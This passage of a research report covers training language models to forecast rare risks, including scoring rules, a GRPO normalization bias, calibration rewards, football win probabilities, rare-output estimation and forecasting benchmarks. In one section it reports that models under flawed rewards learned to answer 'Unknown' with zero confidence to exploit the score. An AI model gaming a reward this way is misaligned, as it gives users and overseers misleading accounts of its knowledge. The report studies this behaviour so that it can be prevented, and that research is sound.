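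With a minimum of 0.1%, the best forecast for any risk below about 0.27% is 0. The main ALPHABET results used the Brier score, which avoids this flaw, but the mistake is easy to make because the minimum looks like a minor technical safeguard.

### A training step that pushes small risks to zero

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a popular algorithm for training language models to reason. For each group of answers to the same question, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division can make training more stable, but it undoes the balance between large and small rewards that a proper score depends on.

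The eight forecasts from the earlier example show the problem. The table gives the training signal for three of them, first without the division and then with it. A positive number makes the model more likely to give that answer.

| | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | +0.0024 | +0.0003 | −0.0036 |
| Event | −0.0576 | +0.0003 | +0.0564 |
| Average if the risk is 5% | −0.0006 | +0.0003 | −0.0006 |
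| No event, after division | +1.40 | +0.16 | −2.14 |
| Event, after division | −1.83 | +0.01 | +1.79 |
| Average if the risk is 5%, after division | +1.24 | +0.15 | −1.94 |

Without the division, one event can outweigh many non-events, and the correct forecast of 5% does best. The division makes the signal from an event similar in size to the signal from a non-event. Non-events are 19 times as common, so they dominate, and training favors the forecast of 2%.

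The same thing happens with any proper score if the forecasts in a group are close together. Let m be their average and s their standard deviation. Over such a narrow range, the reward changes almost in a straight line as the forecast x changes. Call the slope of this line a if the event happens, and −b if it doesn't, where a and b are positive. If the event happens, a forecast's reward differs from the average by a(x − m), and the standard deviation of the rewards is as. Dividing one by the other cancels a and leaves (x − m)/s. If the event doesn't happen, b cancels in the same way and leaves −(x − m)/s. When the true risk is r, the average signal is

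$$r\,\frac{x-m}{s}-(1-r)\,\frac{x-m}{s} = (2r-1)\,\frac{x-m}{s}.$$

For any risk r below one half, 2r − 1 is negative, so training favors forecasts below the group's average. This is true whatever that average is, so the forecasts keep falling even after they pass the true risk. Forecasts for risks above one half rise toward 1 for the same reason. An advisor trained this way would understate the risk of unlikely disasters and overstate the risk of likely ones.

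Without the division, the average signal is (ra − (1 − r)b)(x − m). Under the Brier score, a is 2(1 − m) and b is 2m, so the signal becomes 2(r − m)(x − m). This is zero when the group's average, m, equals the true risk, r.

The division also acts like a penalty weight. Under a proper score, a/b equals (1 − m)/m, so cancelling the slopes is equivalent to multiplying the weight of events by m/(1 − m). The best forecast's odds then equal the honest odds times the weight, as with the weighted scores that reward alarmism, but here the weight is below 1 for any group that forecasts less than 50%. If the true risk is 1% and the group correctly forecasts 1%, events count for only 1/99 as much as they should, and the best forecast becomes about 1 in 9,800. As the group moves toward this figure, the weight shrinks and the best forecast falls further.

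*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified the bias and derived the more general formula behind this calculation. It also showed that the division does little harm when the forecasts in a group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the rewards then vary equally whether or not the event happens. The bias appears as training makes the forecasts converge on the true risk.

The first test used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, each with a known probability. A very simple model could choose any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and the reward was the log score. With the division, the model ended up giving 1% for every category with a probability below one half and 99% for every category above it, and its average calibration error was 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002. A language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments had a calibration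 error of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

In both experiments, yes-or-no accuracy was almost the same with and without the division, because pushing 30% down to 1% doesn't change which outcome the model considers more likely. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. The made-up questions are a good way to catch it, and they could also include much smaller risks. A developer could generate outcomes at a rate of 1 in 1,000, train on them and see whether the forecasts settle near 0.1%, without waiting for real disasters.

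The same pattern appears in forecasts of real events. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% when they used the division, with many at exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and described the chance as "almost zero". Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. This doesn't prove that the second model's less extreme forecasts were better, since some events really are that unlikely. Some of the second model's answers also mixed English with Chinese or turned into gibberish.

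Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained their agent with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log score, and evaluated each version on 3,188 forecasts. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

| | Brier score | Log penalty | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, with division | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier reward, without division | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
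| Log reward, with division | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log reward, without division | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

The log-reward results are clearer evidence than the Brier-reward results. In the Brier-reward runs, close to half of the gap in Brier score comes from unusable forecasts, which receive the worst possible score. The log-trained versions had almost equal numbers of unusable forecasts, yet the version with the division still did much worse. In the main results, the untrained agent scored 0.731, and a forecaster who gave every option the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore seems to have left the agent worse than it started.

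Accuracy again did not differ significantly, and the harm was mostly to calibration. Ye and colleagues also proved that when a question has more than two possible outcomes, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes, depending on how much the rewards vary for each outcome. In their own runs, it made the forecasts too extreme.

Leaving out the division solves the problem, and many recent forecasting projects do so, including the comparison of five scores. Bereket and Leskovec also tested PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't use this division, and both gave well-calibrated forecasts. If the reward is the Brier score, the signal for rare events is still weak, so even a small additional bias in training could outweigh it.

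### When the model also chooses the answer

So far, the developer has chosen the event and the model has only supplied a probability. An advisor may also have to decide what to warn about. If a town asks which fault is most likely to make its dam fail, the advisor has to name one and say how confident it is. If the reward measures only calibration, the advisor can get a perfect score by naming a fault that the dam can't have and giving it a confidence of zero.

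Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that closes the loophole, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q. It earns one point if the answer is right, minus the Brier penalty for its confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

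$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This always increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The next table compares this reward with three others, assuming the model always reports its true confidence. The first column is for an answer that is certainly wrong.

| Chance that the answer is right | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
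| Brier score only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| One point plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| One point plus double Brier score | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| One point plus log score | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right loses an average of 0.19 points by trying, but loses nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Cheating this way scores better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger bonus for right answers reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. If the bonus is B points and the chance of being right is a small p, an honest attempt scores about p(B + ln p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is small enough because ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Even with a bonus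 of 5 points, cheating scores better when the best available answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score, one whose penalties have a limit, so that a large enough bonus always outweighs them.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition more precise. The double Brier score in the table is bounded, but a one-point bonus is too small for it, so a model gains by cheating when its chance of being right is below 50%. Another reward gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is safe against cheating even though it is unbounded, meaning a confident wrong answer can lose any number of points. To be safe, a proper score must give a right answer given with almost no confidence at least as many points as a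 wrong answer given with the same confidence. The ordinary log score fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues also found that models learn to exploit flawed rewards. They trained a small language model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. When they rewarded only correctness, the model answered 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones correctly. These figures fell to 53% and 10% when the reward was one point plus the double Brier score, and to 20% and 2% when it was one point plus the log score. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The RLCR reward kept accuracy at 63% and 20%. On one set of mathematics problems, however, even the log version reduced accuracy only modestly, so a flawed reward doesn't always lead to obvious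 exploitation.

Damani and colleagues report similar benefits with a larger model. On questions like those it was trained on, the model had a calibration error of 0.03 when trained with RLCR and 0.37 when rewarded only for correctness. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without. On six other sets of questions, RLCR reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still be far too large for warnings about rare events.

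RLCR also gives an advisor little incentive to search for the most likely of several unlikely hazards. The expected reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so replacing a hazard that has a 1% chance of being right with one that has a 2% chance gains only 0.0003 points. Raising the chance of answering a trivia question correctly from 50% to 60% gains 0.11 points, more than 350 times as much.

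## Rewards from measured frequencies: football games and rare model failures

A news event happens only once, so its outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast of 1% was right. When events recur often enough for a developer to measure their frequency, the developer can reward a model for matching that frequency instead of a single outcome. Researchers have used measured frequencies to train a model that forecasts American football games and to test methods of estimating how often language models produce rare outputs.

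### Win probabilities in American football

A team's win probability is its chance of winning given the current state of the game, such as the score and time left. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to state this probability during NFL football games. Rewarding the forecast at each play according to who eventually won did not work, and they give two reasons.

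Scoring forecasts against the result of a single game makes the training signal noisy. If a team with a 99% chance of winning loses, training favors whichever answers gave it the lowest chance. This also corrupts the model's written reasoning, because training reinforces whatever arguments the model gave for those answers.

Outcome rewards don't always fail this way. All five that Turtel and colleagues tested improved calibration on news questions. Football may be harder because all the plays in a game share one result. If a heavy favorite loses, that result counts against dozens of reasonable forecasts.

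Singh and colleagues instead based the reward on r, the rate at which teams in similar past situations had won. The reward for a forecast x is −(x − r)², a squared penalty like the Brier score's, so the best forecast is r. The rates come from past results, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

Using a measured rate as the target also avoids the bias that pushes estimates of small risks toward zero when GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Every answer to a question is compared with the same measured rate r, so the division changes only the size of the update. The answer closest to r still gets the highest normalized reward.

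Singh and colleagues tried two ways to protect the reasoning. In direct prediction, the model states a probability without writing any reasoning. With a gradient mask, the model still reasons in writing, but training adjusts only how it produces the final number. The mask preserved the link between the reasoning and the forecast, which ordinary training broke. DCPO, a method described in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), similarly trains the words of the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The mask is attractive for warnings because a town told that its dam is dangerous will want to know why.

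With direct prediction, the trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had not been trained on the task. But the two models had the same Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. So the frontier model either discriminated slightly better or was miscalibrated by too little to affect the score.

A conventional statistical model fitted to tables of game data also reached the same Brier score, and the market did slightly better than all three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the market's advantage came from live information that the models didn't have. That is plausible, because three very different methods with the same inputs are unlikely to reach the same score unless they have extracted most of the useful information from those inputs. The matching scores also mean that the language model learned little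 that a much simpler model could not.

Market prices are an imperfect standard for small probabilities. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analyzed 23 million trades from Kalshi, a US exchange, on who would win sports games. Prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near expiry. A team's chance of winning usually falls to 1% only late in a game, so prices may be least reliable for the forecasts that most resemble disaster warnings.

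### How much noise a measured rate removes

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. If we record 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, a single outcome has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The average of 10,000 independent cases has a variance 10,000 times smaller. The table shows how this affects a squared-penalty comparison between a correct forecast of 1% and an exaggerated forecast of 2%.

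| | One outcome | Rate from 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target | 0.0099 | 0.00000099 |
| Standard deviation of the target | 10 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Average lead of the correct forecast | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation of that lead | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

In both columns, the correct forecast leads by an average of (0.02 − 0.01)². This lead is only a twentieth of its standard deviation when the reward uses a single outcome, but five standard deviations when it uses the measured rate. One question is therefore enough to tell the two forecasts apart with the measured rate.

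The extra precision comes entirely from the 10,000 past outcomes. A model trained on each of those outcomes separately would receive the same information in total, but in noisy pieces that could mislead it during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment that could measure the harm this noise does. The experiment rewards one version of a model as if the correct probability were known, another for matching a single outcome, and a third only for using the correct format. The third version shows how much of any improvement comes from learning to give a usable answer.

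For rarer events, 10,000 cases are not enough. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, they contain one event on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The measured rate would then be zero, and the model would learn that the event is impossible. Measuring a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 events, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 requires about a million cases.

The cases must also be independent, and plays from the same game are not. If the 10,000 plays come from 2,500 games, four from each, there are only 2,500 separate results and the standard deviation doubles to 0.2 percentage points. The NFL plays 272 regular-season games a year, so 10,000 independent results would take almost 37 seasons, even if the same situation arose in every game. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) uses a simplified simulation of football to show how hard it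 is to estimate win probabilities from such noisy and highly correlated data.

### Who decides which cases are similar

Before measuring a rate, someone has to decide which past cases count as similar. Suppose a group of 10,000 cases contains 5,000 with a true risk of 0.2% and 5,000 with a true risk of 1.8%. The measured rate will be about 1%, and a model rewarded for matching it will learn to forecast 1% for every case. Its forecasts will be calibrated across the group but wrong by 0.8 percentage points in each case. Collecting more cases won't reduce this error, which is eight times the sampling error.

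Narrower groups reduce this error but contain fewer cases. Sorting 10,000 cases by the answers to ten yes-or-no questions creates 1,024 groups with an average of about ten cases each. Xu and colleagues note that grouping situations by similarity therefore leaves some noise. They describe a similar trade-off with market prices, which can provide frequent, less noisy rewards but may reflect herding or too few traders.

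A more serious problem is that the reward penalizes a model for using relevant information that is missing from the table of past cases. Suppose teams in a certain situation have won 1% of the time, but the opposing quarterback has just been injured, which raises the true chance to 3%. If the table doesn't record injuries, a model that predicts 3% scores 0.0004 worse than one that predicts 1%, whereas with an ordinary outcome reward it would score 0.0004 better on average.

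The same would happen to an advisor trained on the failure rates of dams grouped by age, height and material. If an inspector reported fresh seepage at one dam, the advisor would score best by ignoring it. Developers could reduce this risk by using measured rates early in training and actual outcomes later, so that the advisor can learn when to depart from the group rate. The rewards in the later stage would be noisy again, and the advisor would need to see enough failures to learn that seepage matters.

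### Estimating how often a model produces a rare output

When the event is something a language model does, researchers can create as many cases as their computing budget allows. They can run a small model billions of times and count how often it produces a particular output. They can then use this nearly exact rate to test methods that need less computation. Those methods matter because nobody can run billions of tests on every large model before its release.

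Wu and Hilton (2024) set up such a test with three very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each source, they picked 256 words or word fragments that the model produced at rates between one in 100,000 runs and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these rates using the equivalent of only 65,536 runs, too few to expect a typical one of these outputs to appear even once.

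One approach is importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces a certain output once in a million samples. A researcher changes the sampling so that the output appears once in ten samples, which is 100,000 times as often, and counts each occurrence as 1/100,000. The estimated rate is still 1 in a million, but 1,000 samples now include about 100 occurrences, while ordinary sampling would almost certainly produce none.

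*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories but few or none at the extremes. With about the same amount of generated text, a reweighted method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Some of the most extreme estimates changed substantially when the sampling runs were twice as long, so probably only their order of magnitude is reliable. Many of the hardest stories to read were long strings of repeated syllables.

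Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an example, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the network's internal state. One method splits that state on each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. But the parts aren't fully independent, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this method tends to overestimate the rarest outputs.

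Both approaches beat ordinary sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling generally did best. But many of the methods often estimated exactly zero, which their score could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Nobody would have those rates in a real application, so the ranking doesn't show how the unadjusted methods would perform.

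### A score for very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true rate and x the estimate, the penalty is

$$\frac{p}{x}-\ln\frac{p}{x}-1.$$

It depends only on the ratio of p to x, so mistaking 1 in a billion for 1 in 100 million costs as much as mistaking 1% for 10%. An estimate of zero makes the penalty infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a more flexible score,

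$$\int_p^x \frac{c-p}{(c+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dc,$$

which is the weighted sum of losses over warning thresholds c that underlies every proper score. The weight is now 1/(c + ε)^α. A larger α puts more weight on low thresholds, and the small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero.

α determines whether exaggeration or understatement receives the larger penalty. The table shows the penalties for tenfold errors when ε is negligible, scaled so that they don't depend on how rare the event is. Only figures in the same row can be compared.

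| α | Equivalent score for small risks | Tenfold exaggeration | Tenfold understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1 | Log | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | – | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 1.40 | 6.70 |

For small risks, Itakura–Saito thus reverses the log score's asymmetry and penalizes understatement about five times as much as exaggeration. Each of these scores is still proper, unlike a score that gives actual disasters extra weight, so the asymmetry affects only how they rank inaccurate estimates.

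When Parulekar and Liu average the score over events of different rarity, they multiply each penalty by p^(α−2) so that a tenfold error counts equally for every event. They point out that stating the true rates still gives the lowest total. But the weighting may change the best answer for a forecaster who is unsure of the true rate, because the weight depends on that rate.

The forecaster in the earlier example thinks a dam's risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. At α = 2 the multiplier is always 1, and the best report is the mean, 0.37%. At α = 1.5 the multiplier is 1/√p, which counts the lowest possibility ten times as heavily as the highest, and the best report drops to 0.1%. Because α = 1.5 treats exaggeration and understatement equally, it is a fair measure of relative error, but using it as a training reward would encourage complacency. A developer could avoid this by leaving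 out the multiplier.

Parulekar and Liu used their score to compare the earlier methods with a new one, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A 1 in a million chance, for example, equals the chance of passing six steps in a row when each has a 1 in 10 chance. The method starts with a set of the network's internal states and keeps those that come closest to producing the target output. It copies and varies these, then repeats the process with a stricter standard. It estimates the event's probability by multiplying the shares that pass each step.

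At α = 1.5, the new method did better than all the earlier ones on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. At α = 2, the recombination method did best, because it tends to overestimate and this setting penalizes overestimates only lightly. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The best method therefore depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, which someone has to decide before looking at the results.

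Even the "true" rates are uncertain for the rarest outputs. An output with a rate of 1 in a billion is expected to appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative error of about 48%. The new method's advantage was concentrated among rare outputs, where this uncertainty is greatest. The estimation errors were larger still, typically from a factor of four to a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the method and setting. The new method also samples internal states that may not correspond to any real text, so Parulekar and Liu present its results as diagnostic evidence and not as a guarantee of safety.

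### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. If each query has a 1-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find none, but a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from small tests.

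The method estimates the probability that each test query will produce a failure, even if none has occurred. It does this either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words. It then extrapolates from the ten queries with the highest probabilities, using a pattern from the statistics of extreme values in which every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected probability by a constant factor.

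Suppose the riskiest query in 10 has a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest in 100 about 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a quarter, from −9.2 to −6.9. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches −2.9 for the riskiest query in 100,000, which is a failure probability of about 5%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A typical forecast was therefore useful, but if those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

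The method understated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of extrapolating from the riskiest ones, understated it in 72%, because the curve mostly reflected ordinary queries and underestimated how dangerous the worst ones were. In a separate test on how to allocate a testing budget, the extrapolation method tended to overestimate slightly, and more so the further it extrapolated. Both kinds of error would be easy to miss without a measured answer to compare with.

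Jones and colleagues forecast failures in simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and drew the queries for both from the same source. Real users may ask new kinds of questions, and some will change their approach when a model refuses. The forecasts would not account for either.

### Using measured rates to prepare for risks without them

If the true rate is known to be 1 in 100,000, a developer can tell from a single question that an advisor's estimate of 1% is far too high. Detecting an error of this size from outcomes alone would take hundreds of them. A developer could therefore collect thousands of questions with measured answers, hide the answers, and give the advisor only the results of a small test. The advisor would then get practice with risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which almost never appear in news questions.

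Such practice is most likely to help if the new risk arises in the same way as the measured ones. Failure rates from one batch of valves are a good guide to the next batch from the same factory. They also help estimate the risk of valve failure in a dam that uses those valves, but not the chance that its foundation gives way. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the hardest part is deciding which past cases are relevant, and the football model got no practice at this because its developers had already grouped the cases.

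Training would prepare the advisor better if it provided descriptions of individual cases and let the advisor decide which ones to compare. The test should use a field that was absent from training, with rates far lower than any the advisor had seen. Damani and colleagues found that calibration training on factual and mathematical questions can carry over to new subjects, but the errors there remained much larger than on familiar material. If the advisor failed such a test, people would have little reason to trust its estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a disaster that has never happened. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the advisor could still choose the wrong comparisons for that disaster and no measured rate would reveal the mistake.

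## Epidemics and price bubbles: where stronger models forecast worse

Many warnings require estimating an amount. A hospital preparing for an epidemic needs to know how many patients may arrive, and the probability of a "large" outbreak gives it little to plan with. An advisor can instead give a range, including a high figure that it expects the actual number to exceed only one time in ten.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe a test in which language models make both yes-or-no and numerical forecasts about the same simulated events. In a companion study from May 2026, they found that more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions but worse on the numerical ones, at least for events far ahead.

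### A game with a hidden future

The test uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, make discoveries and fight each other. A program plays a game up to turn 60 and writes a report of about 300 lines, with each civilization's treasury, territory and technologies at five-turn intervals and a list of events. The program then continues the game without showing the forecasters what happens. The forecasters answer questions about the state of the game at 30-turn intervals, from turn 90 to turn 270.

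The questions come in pairs. In one game, a civilization called Komi had 19 cities at turn 60. One question asks whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240, and the other asks how many it will have then. For the numerical question, the model gives its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should be at or below the 90th percentile nine times in ten.

Outcomes are available at once, and no model can have read about them during training. The researchers also asked nine models for figures already printed in the report. The answers were almost perfect, so misreading the report can't explain the bad forecasts.

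### Opposite results from two scores

The May study compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. It measured their general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between ability and forecasting skill. The correlation is 1 if stronger models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

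On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation between model strength and forecasting performance was +0.45 under the Brier score. On the numerical questions about turn 270, it was −0.42 under the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. The type of question did not cause this reversal, because it also appeared within the numerical questions. When the researchers turned those forecasts into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome, stronger models again did better under the Brier score (+0.50), though they did worse under the CRPS of the same forecasts (−0.51). Both of these correlations cover the four quantities that often fall during a game: treasury, territory, population and number of cities.

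An invented example shows how this can happen. Two advisors forecast an epidemic's weekly case count 20 weeks ahead. The epidemic fades, and the actual count is 600.

| | Advisor A | Penalty | Advisor B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 200 | 40 | 300 | 30 |
| 25th percentile | 500 | 25 | 500 | 25 |
| 50th percentile | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 100 |
| 75th percentile | 3,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 350 |
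| 90th percentile | 6,000 | 540 | 1,000,000 | 99,940 |
| Approximate CRPS | | 562 | | 40,178 |
| Chance of more than 2,000 cases | 37.5% | | 25% | |
| Brier score for that question | | 0.14 | | 0.06 |

Advisor B does at least as well as A on every line except the 90th percentile, where its figure is absurd. If the only question is whether there will be more than 2,000 cases, B scores better, and changing its 90th percentile to ten thousand or ten billion would not affect the result.

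Asking about a much higher threshold wouldn't help much. Drawing a straight line between B's top two percentiles gives a 17.5% chance of more than 500,000 cases. If cases don't exceed that number, the Brier penalty is only 0.03. The CRPS is much harsher because it adds up small penalties like this one over almost a million thresholds.

### Scoring each percentile separately

The penalties in the table come from a rule called the pinball loss. If a forecaster states x for the percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th) and the outcome is y, the penalty is

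$$\tau\,(y-x)\ \text{ if } y \ge x, \qquad (1-\tau)(x-y)\ \text{ if } y < x.$$

Raising x slightly increases the penalty by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is lower and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is higher. If F(x) is the probability of an outcome below x, the expected penalty changes at a rate of (1 − τ)F(x) − τ(1 − F(x)), which simplifies to F(x) − τ. The expected penalty is smallest where this rate is zero, at the true percentile, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Averaging the penalty over all percentiles and doubling it gives the CRPS, and averaging over only five approximates it.

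The penalty for a 90th-percentile forecast is 0.1 for each case it is too high and 0.9 for each case it is too low. If a missing bed does nine times as much harm as an empty one, a hospital faces the same trade-off and should prepare for the 90th percentile, which with B's forecast would mean a million beds for 600 patients.

Scoring each percentile separately shows which part of a forecast is wrong. In the May study, stronger models did worse mainly at the 90th percentile. They gave wider ranges and set the upper end especially high, which helped when growth continued but produced enormous overestimates when it ended.

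Game treasuries were the clearest case. In 91% of simulated cases, the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak. Lee and colleagues report that at the two longest horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes were below the forecast 10th percentile. The correlation between model ability and forecasting skill at turn 270 was −0.46 for treasuries but +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall. The other three quantities that can fall also had negative correlations, but none was significant alone. Their combined correlation was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

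At turn 270, outcomes for the four quantities that can fall exceeded the forecast 90th percentile 39% of the time on average, where 10% would be correct. Stronger models came closer to 10%, but when things turned out well, their 90th percentile was too high by a wider margin. A user who acts at a fixed threshold would mostly benefit from the stronger model, but one whose spending rises in proportion to the forecast could lose heavily.

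### Growth that speeds up

To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The number of new infections each day is βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the rate of transmission. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow by a roughly constant percentage each day. Growth slows as fewer people remain to infect. The researchers also cut β by 30% to 70% at some point between day 70 and day 149, as a public health measure might.

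The language models received 60 days of rising numbers, with no indication of what they measured, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Extending the trend that far gives absurd results. If 100 daily cases grow by 10% a day, they will reach about 49 billion after 210 days, six times the world's population.

The correlation between ability and skill was −0.62 on these epidemics. It was +0.61 on a control set in which the numbers rose in a straight line and then crashed, and +0.70 on another in which straight-line growth was followed by a permanent drop. A crash alone therefore doesn't put stronger models at a disadvantage. The researchers conclude that the problem needs both accelerating growth and a break in it. They did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, so the experiments support the role of acceleration much better than the role of the break.

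Ability also varies with a model's developer, training data and age, so a correlation across 28 models can't show what makes the forecasts worse. The researchers therefore compared Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Each of these four versions continued each of the same 100 series ten times, and the spread of the continuations served as its forecast. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series.

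| | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight-line growth, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion | 5.8 |

The epidemics were simulated in populations of at most a million. Larger model size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the error on the typical series but increased it at least tenfold in 41% of series. In the larger model, post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 63% of series, and the error on the typical series also rose. At 16 days ahead, the four versions (each model with and without post-training) performed much more alike, and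 post-training did not increase the error tenfold in any epidemic.

The unfamiliar format, a bare list of numbers to continue, is unlikely to be the main cause of the damage, because it did little harm on straight-line growth. It could still have caused some of the damage, since an assistant is not meant to continue such lists. Post-training combines several steps, including training on human preferences and safety training. Meta has not released the intermediate versions, so this experiment cannot show which step caused the damage.

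### Epidemics, house prices and inflation in the real world

The same pattern appeared in COVID-19 cases from 60 countries, house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The correlation was −0.49 for COVID-19, but the housing and inflation samples are too small to estimate it precisely.

The three sets were chosen because their growth was known to have ended. Grading only booms that ended favors whoever predicted the lowest figures, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. If the sets had included booms that lasted longer than expected, high upper estimates would sometimes have scored well. The results show that the error occurs, but not how common it is.

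The measles sample is broader, with 1,339 state-seasons from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. Each state-season covers one US state from July to the following June. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. It depends partly on three Mistral models of middling ability that forecast unusually well. Without them, the 16-week correlation weakens to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

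The May study presented the measles data as a natural sample, but a November paper also titled *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes it more cautiously. The researchers included only seasons with a sufficiently large outbreak and looked at the whole season to pick a starting point before the peak, so cases were more likely to rise than in an ordinary week. This helps explain why the outcome at 20 weeks exceeded the forecast 75th percentile 82% of the time, averaged over 28 models, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. Models usually set their upper estimates for measles too low, although the worst scores came from a few enormous overestimates. Some models had an average error of more than 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the best.

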